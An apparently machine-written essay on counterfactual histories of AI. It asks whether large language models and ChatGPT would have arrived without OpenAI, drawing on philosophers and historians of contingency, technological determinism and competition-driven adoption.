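# Technological Inevitability and Contingency in Counterfactual Histories of AI

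## The question about OpenAI and the ideas needed to ask it

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes ChatGPT. Its founders announced it in December 2015, and people who work on AI or worry about it still argue over what would be different if OpenAI had not been founded. Some call the founding a mistake and others defend it, but both sides rely on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened had some past event been different. Nobody can observe the world that such a claim describes. "Google would have built it anyway" is openly counterfactual, but counterfactuals often read like plain history. "OpenAI sped up the race" is one of these, because it means that the race would have been slower without OpenAI.

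### What happened between 2015 and 2026

On December 11, 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company that would advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole." Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. Donors committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. OpenAI promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish. Its argument for a new lab was that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

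OpenAI's promise of openness had a limit from the start. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the press release on the day of the announcement, and in that version the founders wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely." The copy now on OpenAI's site lacks "safely."

In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman, by then its chief executive, recalled 15 people trying to work out how to make progress in early 2016. By 2017 they had a program that played the video game Dota, a language model that had learned something about the meaning of text, and a method for training AI on human preferences. Altman wrote that they already knew they had to scale each of these up with far more computing power. He was writing after ChatGPT had succeeded, so his account may make the path to it seem more direct than it seemed in 2017.

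Language turned out to be the most important research direction. A large language model is a neural network, a program that learns its behavior from data instead of following handwritten rules. Its basic training task is to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Because that text contains examples of translation, summary, question answering and much else, the model picks up some skill at those tasks without separate training for each. Scaling means improving such a model mainly by making it larger and training it on more text with more computing power, with little change to its design. The gains are regular enough that researchers can fit a curve to the results of small models and estimate how well a much larger one will perform before training it.

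GPT-2 was the first of OpenAI's language models to draw wide attention. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 14, 2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. It was a direct enlargement of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. OpenAI withheld the full model, citing the risk that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, and released a much smaller version. In May it switched to what it called staged release. According to MIT Technology Review, the sequence began with a version 8% of the full size, followed by one about a quarter of the size, and so on up to the complete model, which OpenAI released in November 2019.

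That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that its work required a lot of capital for computing power, and that building a product to pay for it would have changed its focus. Instead, it planned to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. The deal was in tension with OpenAI's ideals of 2015, and Kahn (2019) drew attention to the contrast in the headline *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*.

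It became clearer why the money mattered in January 2020. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models of different sizes at OpenAI and measured their loss, a score of how badly a model predicts the next word. Loss fell along a power law as model size, data or computing power grew, so long as the other two were not holding it back. The shape of the network (how deep, how wide) made little difference. The gains were steady but expensive. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by only about 5%, and on their fitted curve, ten times the computing power, optimally allocated, cuts it by about 11%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) classes such curves as local empirical models, not as a universal theorem. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) credits the observation that performance changes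 predictably with scale to earlier work, published in 2017 by Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described a model of 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, built by what the paper called a relatively straightforward scaling up. Given a few worked examples in its input, GPT-3 could often do a task that nobody had specifically trained it to do. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which is based on a discussion among researchers, reported that they found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Brown and colleagues also listed models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, built by Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, that came out between GPT-2 and GPT-3.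 GPT-3 was still ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind.

Seven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 (Fortune, 2026). They wanted a company that more clearly put safety first, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). On November 19, 2026, Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market worth $1.75 trillion.

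OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, presenting it as a free research preview meant to gather feedback (OpenAI, 2022). It had used human ratings of the chatbot's answers to fine-tune it from a model that finished training early that year. Comparable systems already existed. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported at the launch that Google had a conversational model called LaMDA, and that its sister company DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, a chatbot that was also trained with human feedback and could look things up online. Neither company had opened its system to the general public in the way OpenAI did.

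A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models of its time. By late 2026 the field was crowded. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) described the top of the American field as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. Gul counted dozens of companies in China making competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and the food-delivery company Meituan released a model in June 2026 trained without any Nvidia hardware.

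The number of labs building such models today shows how many organizations can build them now. It is much weaker evidence of how many would have tried in 2019, because by 2026 everyone in the field had seen OpenAI's results. Some of these labs also grew out of OpenAI. Anthropic's founders came from there, and Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, later founded xAI. Without OpenAI, the other labs would therefore not all be the same.

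### Whether, when and in what form

Asking what would be different without OpenAI raises three questions that people often conflate: whether the technology would have been developed at all, when, and in what form. Form includes the design of the systems, how openly their makers share them, the safety practices around them, and how the public reacts when they appear.

Many claims about OpenAI address one of these questions but sound as though they address all three. Musk's remark that founding OpenAI sped up the race, reported in July 2026 in The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), is about timing. The founders' case in 2015 was mostly about form. They assumed that human-level AI would one day come within reach and wanted a particular kind of institution to be at the front when it did. The Microsoft announcement has the same structure,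 with its stated mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone "whether built by us or not." Other phrases are ambiguous among the three. A subheading in Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026) calls OpenAI "the company that ushered in the AI boom," which could mean that without OpenAI the boom would not have come, would have come later, or would have come without a chatbot that anyone could try for free.

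Another company would perhaps have built large language models without OpenAI, but it doesn't follow that founding OpenAI changed nothing important. The most common mistake is to confuse whether a technology would have appeared with the form it would have taken. A search company might have kept the same technology internal for years, or a university group might have given it away on the first day, and people would have had quite different things to praise or regret. The opposite mistake is to infer, from how much OpenAI has shaped the present AI scene, that the scene would not exist without it.

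GPT-2 shows how much the three answers can differ. The evidence points fairly clearly to a similar model appearing even without OpenAI. Google researchers had introduced the underlying network design, the transformer, in 2017, and the training text came from the public web. OpenAI acknowledged in its February post that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the work, and that others had published similar hypotheses about gains from more computing power and data. In May OpenAI added that many actors could already train systems about as capable as its 345-million-parameter version.

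It is harder to say when someone else would have built a model like GPT-2 if OpenAI had not. Nvidia trained a larger language model later in 2019, but by then its researchers, like everyone else's, had read about GPT-2. Copying a published result is easier than getting there first, because others already know that the approach works and roughly what it takes. The months between the two models therefore give at best a rough idea of how long the world would have waited without OpenAI, and they probably make the wait look too short. OpenAI made only modest claims for its decision to hold the model back. It believed this would limit who could reproduce the work at first and give researchers more time to discuss the implications.

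The form of GPT-2's release depended heavily on OpenAI's own choices. OpenAI announced the model, withheld it, publicly explained why, and then released it in stages over nine months while outside partners studied it. In August, it still left open the possibility that a partner's findings, or misuse of the version already released, would change its plan for the largest model. Nothing about a 1.5-billion-parameter network required this approach. Another lab could have posted the whole model at once, or quietly used it in a product without publishing anything. It is therefore consistent to believe that something like GPT-2 was nearly certain to appear, that its date could have moved by months or perhaps more, and that the manner of its release was wide open.

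Altman has made a larger claim of the same kind about ChatGPT. In OpenAI's anniversary post, he wrote that releasing early versions of the technology so that society could adapt along with it was controversial at first but has since become the industry standard. If so, OpenAI shaped how its rivals behave as well as how its own products look. But Altman is not a neutral witness, and commercial pressure might have led every lab to the same practice without OpenAI's example.

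Which of the three answers matters most depends on what a person fears or hopes for. Someone who thinks powerful AI may arrive before anyone knows how to control it will care a great deal about a two-year shift and less about which company makes the product. Someone worried about concentrated power may care more about who owns the systems and who is allowed to inspect them than about the date.

Scholars worked on these problems long before AI companies existed. Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery or invention. Its frequency is evidence about whether, and how soon, someone else would have done what a given inventor did. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier, often small, events. It bears mainly on the form a technology takes.

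Two opposed intuitions underlie the quarrel about OpenAI. The first is that any lab is replaceable. On this view, if Altman, Musk and the rest had done something else in December 2015, other people with the same published research, chips and incentives would have built much the same systems. This is roughly what people mean when they call the technology inevitable, though the word needs a stricter definition than everyday speech gives it. The second intuition is that a few founders can set a technology's direction for everyone who comes after them by choosing early what to build, whom to take money from and when to give the public access.

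## What it means for a technology to be inevitable or contingent

People who call a technology inevitable could mean that the laws of nature fixed its arrival (causal determinism), that it would have come whatever anyone did (fatalism), that a well-informed observer could have predicted it (predictability), or that it would still have come if many things had gone differently (robustness). The debate about OpenAI is mainly about robustness, but people often mix in the other three.

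### Why a determined event can still hang on a trifle

Causal determinism is the view that any state of the world is compatible with only one state at each later time. Bouterse (2016) argues in *Nature and history* that determinism is almost completely independent of whether history was bound to end up where it did. Under determinism, each starting point leads to exactly one outcome, but two nearly identical starting points can lead to similar or very different outcomes.

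Under a deterministic law, a small initial difference can have large effects later or almost none. Suppose two worlds differ only by a millimeter in the position of one object. If the law doubles that gap at every step, it exceeds a kilometer after twenty steps. If the law halves the gap instead, even an initial gap of a kilometer shrinks to less than a millimeter in the same number of steps.

Bouterse's example is the shooting of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. A determinist can consistently believe that he might have survived and that the First World War might then not have happened. A historian who knows only that somebody tried to kill the archduke can't tell which of many very similar worlds is ours, and the archduke dies in some of them and lives in others. The war depended on the shooting if those worlds later diverge, but not if nearly all of them end up in a European war anyway.

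Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a course that people's choices do little to alter, and that this course shapes society. Causal determinism does not support this view, because even in a fully determined world, a small change in people's plans could lead to different technology.

Fatalism is the belief that an event will happen whatever anyone does. In a deterministic world, people's choices are among the causes of what happens, so different choices would have had different effects. A fatalist has to deny this, at least for the event in question. Few people who call AI inevitable are fatalists about it, since they would presumably agree that a nuclear war in the 1980s would have delayed it. They usually mean that AI was bound to come as long as civilization and the computer industry continued, which is a claim about robustness that leaves these conditions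 unstated.

Predictability depends on what observers know. *Notes on Ernest Nagel's Philosophy of History* distinguishes the claim that the world is deterministic from the claim that people could predict its course, and concludes that common arguments against historical determinism rely on the fact that human knowledge is incomplete. An event can be predictable without being robust. On November 29, 2022, an OpenAI employee who knew the plans could have predicted with near certainty that the company would release ChatGPT the next day, although its leaders could still have called off the release. Robust events can also be unpredictable. OpenAI's founders may have been right that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, but that is no evidence that its arrival depended on any particular lab.

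### Sensitivity to initial conditions

In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem defines an event as contingent to the degree that it is sensitive to initial conditions, and necessary to the degree that it is robust to changes in them. Kinzel's *State of the field*, a survey of the debate about contingency in science, calls a process contingent when similar starting points lead to different kinds of effect, and necessary when different starting points lead to the same effect.

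Ben-Menahem claims three advantages for this view. It doesn't treat everything that has a cause as necessary, or everything contingent as chance. It lets historians describe how human action makes a difference without first settling whether the will is free. It also allows for tendencies in history without supposing that history has a goal. This last advantage is useful for technology, because someone can think that computing tended toward large language models without thinking that they were the goal of earlier computer science.

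Redundant causes often make an outcome insensitive to changes in earlier conditions. Historians call an event overdetermined when several causes were present and any one of them would have been enough. Bakaiev (2019), in *The (Im)possible Ways of History*, argues that the more such causes an event has, the less difference it makes to change one of them. If five labs are working toward the same model, removing one changes little, unless the other four took up the work because of that lab.

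How contingent a development is also depends on the kind of institution involved. In *Contingency and History* (2022), the philosopher Kim Sterelny compared robust and fragile stretches of human history. He identified command-and-control institutions as one important source of contingency, and population-level processes structured by relatively stable institutions as one important source of robustness. The history of AI includes both. Many firms and buyers together drove down the price of computing, whereas a small group at one company decided to put a chatbot online.

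The idea of sensitivity does not specify which conditions to vary. The arrival of a technology might be insensitive to who runs a particular company but very sensitive to a war that closes the chip factories. Northcott (2026), in *Historical Necessity*, also defines necessity by causal sensitivity, and accepts that this makes necessity always relative and a property of historical explanations, not of history itself. The claim "World War One was inevitable" is therefore incomplete until the speaker says under which changes the war would still have happened.

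The best-known picture of contingency comes from the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In 1989 he imagined "replaying the tape" of life from the Cambrian explosion, the period more than 500 million years ago when most of the main animal groups appear in the fossil record. Gould thought life would turn out dramatically different the second time. In 2006 the philosopher John Beatty pointed out that Gould alternated between two versions of this experiment. If the tape restarts from exactly the same state and life still turns out differently, the earlier state did not determine the later one, and Beatty calls the outcome "contingent per se." If Gould first changes some small detail and life then turns out differently, the outcome is "contingent upon" that detail, though it may still be perfectly predictable from each starting point. *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*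 (Martin 2013) describes and builds on Beatty's distinction.

Claims about OpenAI are of the "contingent upon" kind, because they concern what would have followed if OpenAI had not been founded in December 2015. But contingency per se also affects how to make the comparison. If the same starting point can lead to several outcomes, then even with OpenAI, a model like GPT-3 might have appeared in 2019 or in 2023. Comparing actual history with a single imagined one would then mix OpenAI's contribution with luck. It is better to compare the range of possible histories with OpenAI to the range without it.

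Contingency does not require randomness in nature. Martin distinguishes indeterminist contingency, where the course of history is random, from incompleteness contingency, where a chosen set of causes is too small to determine the outcome. Gould's argument with other biologists was partly about incompleteness, since he held that natural selection alone could not explain every feature of an organism. Similarly, nobody could work out the date of ChatGPT's release from chip prices and published research alone, even if a longer list of causes would determine it exactly.

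### Whether successful science had to reach its results

Philosophers of science have their own version of this dispute. Hacking (2000), in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, asked whether, if an investigation's results are correct, any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would contain or imply them. Inevitabilists answer yes, while contingentists think a science not equivalent to ours could have been just as successful.

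In Martin's reconstruction of the debate, Hacking's main example of a contingentist was Andrew Pickering, who argued that twentieth-century physics could have done equally well without arriving at quarks, the particles that make up protons. The physicist Sheldon Glashow took the opposite view and expected intelligent aliens to find laws that match ours. Hacking replied that aliens might never be interested in what protons are made of. An inevitabilist can add the condition that the aliens ask the same questions with the same instruments and assumptions, but then the claim is only that identical investigations have identical results, which is trivial.

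On a scale from 1 (strongly inevitabilist) to 5 (strongly contingentist), Hacking gave himself a 2. He thought it was contingent which questions make sense to scientists at a given time and get asked, but that once they ask a question and nature yields an answer, the answer is more or less inevitable. This fits the scaling of language models rather well. Anyone who measured how performance changes with size would presumably have found a regular curve, as the Baidu researchers did before OpenAI. It is much less clear that anyone else would have spent so heavily, so early, to find out how far the curve went. Hacking's "results" also leave out technological applications, as Kinzel notes, so even if the results are inevitable, which products companies build and when could still be contingent.

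Among Hacking's critics, Léna Soler wanted a stricter test, in which two isolated communities of physicists start from the same point, succeed equally well and end with results that nobody can reconcile. Howard Sankey granted that single results depend on accidents of evidence, instruments and funding, but expected the effects of these accidents to cancel out over many investigations. Martin rejects Hacking's five-point scale because, in his view, the parties disagree about which parts of science could have been different and what those parts depend on, and one number cannot express that. His objection also applies to calling AI "mostly inevitable" without saying whether this means its date, its design or its owners.

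In *Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility*, Kidd (2015) argues that claims of inevitability are either trivial or beyond what any human could know. Saying that quarks were inevitable under certain conditions assumes the questions, methods and institutions that led to quarks, all of which were also contingent. Hacking phrased the challenge to contingentists as "put up or shut up", meaning that they should describe an alternative science or stop claiming that there could have been one. Kidd answers that building an alternative science would take a whole community a long time and enormous resources, so a philosopher's failure to produce one is no evidence that one was impossible. Kinzel doubts that historical evidence can settle the matter, because each side can reject the evidence the other offers.

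The problem is less severe for technology because the claims are smaller. Asking whether Google would have trained a model as large as GPT-3 by 2025 if OpenAI had not existed does not require inventing a rival physics. The conditions are also not trivial, because even with Google's existence and its researchers' skill, its managers might not have paid for the model. Kidd's warning about overconfidence still applies, and more strongly as the time between the change and the event increases.

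### A working definition

A claim that a technology was inevitable needs three things filled in: an event E, a date t, and a class C of altered histories, meaning all the histories that differ from ours in some stated range of ways. The quantity of interest is then

P(E by t | C),

the probability that E has happened by t in a history from that class, where histories that were more likely at the point of departure count for more. E is inevitable if it happens by t in nearly all the histories in C, and contingent if it fails to happen by t in many of them. There is no sharp line, and an event that fails in one history out of ten is a borderline case that neither word describes well.

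The date matters because a later date can only raise the probability that a technology has appeared by then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some kind of model appears by 2022 in 40% of the histories in a class, by 2025 in 85% and by 2030 in 99%. Its appearance is contingent if the date is 2022 and inevitable if the date is 2030. People who disagree about whether it "would have happened anyway" may only have different dates in mind.

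Describing an event more broadly can also raise its probability but never lower it, because every history that contains the narrow event contains the broad one. Bakaiev uses the First World War as an example. A war between European powers that begins on July 28, 1914, has far fewer possible causes than one that begins at some point in the early twentieth century. Nationalism, imperialism and the conflict in the Balkans made a war likely without determining the day it would begin.

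There is no such simple rule for the class of histories, though bigger departures from our history usually make a particular technology less certain. The table below gives rough judgments for four events and two classes. In the first class, Alexander Graham Bell works on the telephone or OpenAI is founded, as in our history, but small accidents and delays differ. In the second, Bell never works on the telephone, or nobody founds OpenAI.

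| Event and date | Small accidents differ | Bell or OpenAI is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A telephone by 1900 | Inevitable | Very probably inevitable |
| Bell's telephone patent by the end of 1876 | Likely but not certain | Impossible |
| A large language model by 2030 | Inevitable | Probably inevitable |
| ChatGPT by November 30, 2022 | Contingent | Impossible |

The two entries are "impossible" only because of their wording. Nobody else could have received Bell's patent or released OpenAI's product, so the entries don't show how much either mattered. But someone else could have invented the telephone itself. Elisha Gray filed a notice of a similar invention at the US patent office on February 14, 1876, the same day as Bell's application, so without Bell the telephone would very probably have appeared before 1900.

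The large language model counts as inevitable by 2030 mainly because the transformer came from Google and several companies had the money and the chips. This judgment depends on considering only counterfactual histories that keep those facts fixed. It would no longer be safe if we included histories in which a war set the computer industry back twenty years. ChatGPT, with its exact release date, is contingent even in the narrower set of histories, because a few weeks of extra testing could have changed that date.

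"A chatbot as capable as ChatGPT, free to the general public, by the end of 2024" is closer to what most people want to know about OpenAI than the row for large language models or the row for ChatGPT, because another company could have brought it about but might not have. "A large language model" is too broad, since it includes a system that Google keeps for its own engineers. "ChatGPT" is too narrow, because removing OpenAI removes it by definition. Someone worried about losing control of powerful AI would do better to describe a level of capability, without specifying that the system is a chatbot.

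### Rerunning history with artificial communities

Probabilities like these are hard to check because history has run only once. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, the mathematicians Hadari and Koberda (2026) propose a way around this for the history of mathematics. They imagine a thousand isolated communities of AI agents that develop mathematics from different starting points. Experimenters would vary the agents' training data, permitted forms of reasoning and standards of proof, then look for concepts that recur across a wide range of conditions, which Hadari and Koberda call "attractors."

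In one version, which closely resembles Gould's tape, experimenters would train a community only on mathematics from before a chosen date, let it work, and compare its concepts with those that human mathematicians later developed. Hadari and Koberda note that telling an existing model to forget later mathematics would not be enough, and that later knowledge could leak in by other routes even with carefully chosen training data.

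They define two kinds of contingency for communities that start from a stated class of practices and reach a common goal, such as explaining a given phenomenon. A concept is developmentally contingent if a version of it emerges in at least one successful history and fails to emerge in at least one other. It is statistically contingent if the share of communities that have it by a fixed time is strictly between 0 and 1. This share counts only communities that reached the goal and for which the experimenters could tell whether the concept was present.

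Suppose that 600 of the thousand communities reach the goal. The comparison is inconclusive for 100 of them, and 450 of the other 500 have the concept, a share of 90%. Resolving the 100 unclear cases could put the share for all 600 anywhere from 75% to about 92%, so Hadari and Koberda want the experimenters to report those cases too. Unclear cases would probably be common. A community might hold a familiar idea in a form so strange that nobody recognizes it, which would make the idea look more contingent than it is.

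This measure is a poor fit for questions about when a technology arrives, for two reasons. It sets such a low threshold for contingency that a concept found in 99.9% of successful communities still counts as contingent, though in ordinary terms it would be inevitable. It also excludes the 400 communities that never reached the goal. That is reasonable when asking whether successful mathematics needs a certain concept, but the failures matter as much as the successes when asking whether a technology would have arrived without a given lab.

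Hadari and Koberda ran no experiment, so they have not shown that any mathematical concept is contingent or inevitable. They suggest starting with a few communities of AI agents that study finite graphs (networks of points and lines) under different rules about keeping a record of examples and conjectures. They write that even this would mainly test whether their measurements mean anything. They also accept that artificial histories may not reveal the contingencies of human history. The agents would share designs and human training data, so a concept might recur because the communities are alike rather than because mathematics leads to it. Their framework also leaves out social, economic and material infrastructure. A rerun of the history of AI would have to include these, because whether another lab would have built GPT-3 depended on investors, cloud contracts and chip supply as well as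 ideas.

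## The argument that a technology arrives once its prerequisites exist

Nobody can rerun the history of AI, so people who think it was inevitable have to argue from the history that happened. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

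Barnett and his two co-authors founded Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They gain if readers believe them, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* objects that people who really thought their cause was inevitable would not need to recruit for it. This objection is weak, because Barnett and colleagues say that people can still hasten the outcome. Drago also has a stake in the debate, since he co-founded another startup, Workshop Labs, and wants engineers to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

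The argument has four premises:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, and nobody chose which depends on which.
2. Societies that face similar problems find the same technologies, and they find them soon after the prerequisites exist.
3. When a technology offers a large economic or military advantage, somebody will build it and competitors will have to adopt it.
4. Bans and regulation can delay such a technology but can't prevent it.

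Barnett and colleagues conclude that AI able to replace human workers entirely will come whatever any company or government decides, but their conclusion doesn't include a date. They claim that P(E by t | C) gets close to 1 for almost any set of human choices if t is late enough. Even if all four premises are true, a model like GPT-3 might have come years later without OpenAI.

### A tree of prerequisites

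The first premise is the hardest to dispute. Nobody could invent the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, or electric lighting before they could generate electricity.

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, gave an earlier version of the argument. He found two claims in Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. The first is that technology develops in a fixed sequence, and the second is that each technology imposes a certain kind of society. Heilbroner accepted the second only in part. He thought computers would certainly bring technicians and bureaucrats, but he couldn't say whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge.

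Heilbroner was bolder about the first claim. He believed societies have to pass through the hand-mill, the steam-mill, the hydroelectric plant and nuclear power in that order. Besides simultaneous invention, his evidence was that technology makes no sudden leaps and that people can predict it in general terms. Nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, and he thought many scientists would be willing to forecast technical capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead. He knew of no empirical studies of the question and said his evidence made the idea plausible but did not prove it.

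Heilbroner then gave two reasons for expecting a sequence. People can't build what nobody understands, and even when they understand it, they need the technical skill and industry to make it. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needs large iron cylinders cast with some precision, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century. Other industries also have to be able to supply the parts, which takes specialized firms and a lot of accumulated capital. On this account, the prerequisites of a large language model include chip factories and data centers as well as the transformer.

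A dependency tree leaves much of the order in which technologies arrive undetermined. If two technologies both need a third but don't need each other, either can come first. Ten technologies that share one prerequisite and are otherwise independent can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders. Drago makes the same point about computer security, where he sees no reason in principle why attack tools must come before defense tools. The tree also doesn't guarantee that anyone will build everything that has become possible.

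Heilbroner accepted much of this. He claimed a fixed sequence only for societies that want to develop productive technology, and he thought that rewards and public policy influence where those societies apply it. Making goods from interchangeable parts failed to take hold in France and then in England, but it succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labor was expensive and there was no guild tradition. Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism is a problem of one historical period, in which markets and science drive technical change and the means of controlling it are still rudimentary. His class of histories is therefore much narrower than that of Barnett and colleagues, and it leaves out histories in which the public gains firm control over technology.

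Smith (1994) reprinted Heilbroner's article in *Does Technology Drive History?* and credited the article with renewing the debate among historians. In 1990, the political scientist Bruce Bimber had already pointed out that people used "technological determinism" for three different ideas. The first and strictest is that the present state of technology and the laws of nature allow only one future. The second is that a society has come to value efficiency so highly that it no longer debates what its machines are for. The third is only that technologies have effects that nobody foresaw. Bimber thought that only the first deserved the name, because the other two attribute events to people's values or their ignorance.

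Barnett and colleagues seem to have the strict sense in mind when they attribute the future to "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives." But unlike physical constraints, economic incentives depend on property law, on what buyers want and on who has money to invest, and governments often change these things. The third premise therefore has to give a reason to think that people can't escape the incentives.

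### Societies that developed apart

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues note that both had irrigated fields, cities with rectangular street grids, dyed cotton clothing, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and standing armies. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to the separate evolution of camera-like eyes in vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses).

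This comparison is about as close as human history comes to Gould's replayed tape, and the similarities are striking. But Barnett and colleagues chose the similarities after the fact, and many are very broad, such as "monumental stone architecture", which covers almost any large stone building. It would be just as easy to list differences. The Spanish had iron tools, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of these. From these two cases alone, one would have to conclude that the development of ocean-going ships by 1519 was contingent.

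Spain had also borrowed some of the shared inventions from elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues list the concept of zero, which reached Spain from India by way of the Arab world. Spain had drawn on ideas from much of Europe, Asia and North Africa, so the comparison is between two large regions, each made up of peoples who traded and copied from one another. Very few regions have been isolated from each other for so long, so the sample is tiny.

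Drago's main counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the inventions that distant civilizations made independently. People in Mesoamerica, the region where the Aztecs and the Maya lived, put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. They did have good roads, including a Maya causeway that ran almost straight for more than sixty miles. Some historians argue that they had no carts because they lacked suitable animals to pull them. Drago answers that people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas loaded cargo onto llamas but never used the wheel.

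The wheeled toys found in Mesoamerica support the idea that the same inventions recur, since they show that somebody there thought of the wheel. But they count against the claim that widespread use soon follows. Drago gives other examples of long gaps. Greek craftsmen built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years.

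A determinist can reply that carts did come to Mexico and that complex machinery did return. Drago calls this reply unfalsifiable, and it is unless the determinist says by when a technology should arrive. The Spanish brought carts to Mexico, which shows that a useful technology spreads once people come into contact with it, but not that the Aztecs would have built carts on their own.

Some sociologists object instead that while a technology is young, people don't agree on what problem it should solve. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the bicycle the standard example in the 1980s. Athletic young men saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as fast and daring, while many women and older riders saw it as dangerous. No design was the most efficient for all of them, and manufacturers tried many before most settled on the low "safety" bicycle with air-filled tires. In *Critical Constructivism*,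 the philosopher Andrew Feenberg credits this approach, known as social constructivism, with freeing the study of technology from the assumption that technology follows a single path.

The bicycle did settle into one form, though, and most bicycles have looked much alike since. Barnett and colleagues could fairly describe this as water reaching the valley floor. The case is good evidence that a technology's form can stay unsettled for years while people argue over what it is for, but much weaker evidence about whether some kind of practical bicycle would have appeared.

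### Competition between groups

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, encountered constructivist views as a doctoral student at Cornell. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he recalled wanting to explain large patterns such as Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in how many transistors fit on a chip. People in his department told him that this was technological determinism and that no serious person believed in it. Dafoe thinks the constructivists' methods suited their questions, but that close study of who decided what can't explain trends on that scale.

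Dafoe's own explanation, published in 2015, relies on a form of selection. At first, a new technology is an option that many groups can ignore. Then one group uses it in a way that makes it richer or stronger in war, and its rivals have to adopt the technology or lose resources to that group. Dafoe says technology only opens the door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through." Whether the rivals adopt the technology or lose resources, a growing share of the world's people and wealth ends up in groups that use it.

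A technology can spread without anyone wanting the result. Dafoe mentions the agricultural revolution, after which the median person's health and welfare probably declined for a long time. Farming spread anyway, which he considers unsurprising if farming societies could outcompete their neighbors.

The effect is stronger when the advantage is larger and the competition lasts longer. Suppose two groups start equal, and one adopts a technology that makes its economy grow by 2% a year while the other's stands still. After a century, the adopter's economy is about seven times as large, and the adopter has 88% of the combined wealth. If the technology adds only 0.1% a year, the adopter has a little over half after a century, and the other group can easily carry on without the technology.

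Dafoe's mechanism therefore works only if the groups are competing, the technology helps them compete, and there is enough time for the losers to adopt it or decline. He also thinks the scale of analysis matters a great deal, since constructivists can be right about a few years in one industry while determinists are right about whole civilizations over centuries.

The pressure also varies from one period to another. A study summarized by PoliSciData found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more of them. This fits Dafoe's account, but it also means that the same technology could spread quickly in one century and slowly in another. Some groups escape the pressure altogether. A self-described technodeterminist replies to Barnett and colleagues in *Water Above the Ocean* that the Amish still exist, despite the incentives of modern life. The law protects them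 in the United States, whereas a more efficient neighbor might have conquered them under feudalism.

Even fierce competition does not always determine a technology's direction. Nuclear missiles became steadily more accurate during the Cold War. In a 1990 book, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie traced this trend to particular organizations that wanted to hit small, well-protected military targets and secured the money to do it, rather than to a natural tendency of missile technology. Airlines used similar guidance systems but cared more about reliability and cost, and the accuracy of their systems improved much less.

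Dafoe's mechanism explains adoption better than invention, which is the larger problem for the question about OpenAI. Rivals have a strong reason to follow once one group has gained an advantage from a technology, but somebody has to pay for the first working version before anyone has gained anything from it.

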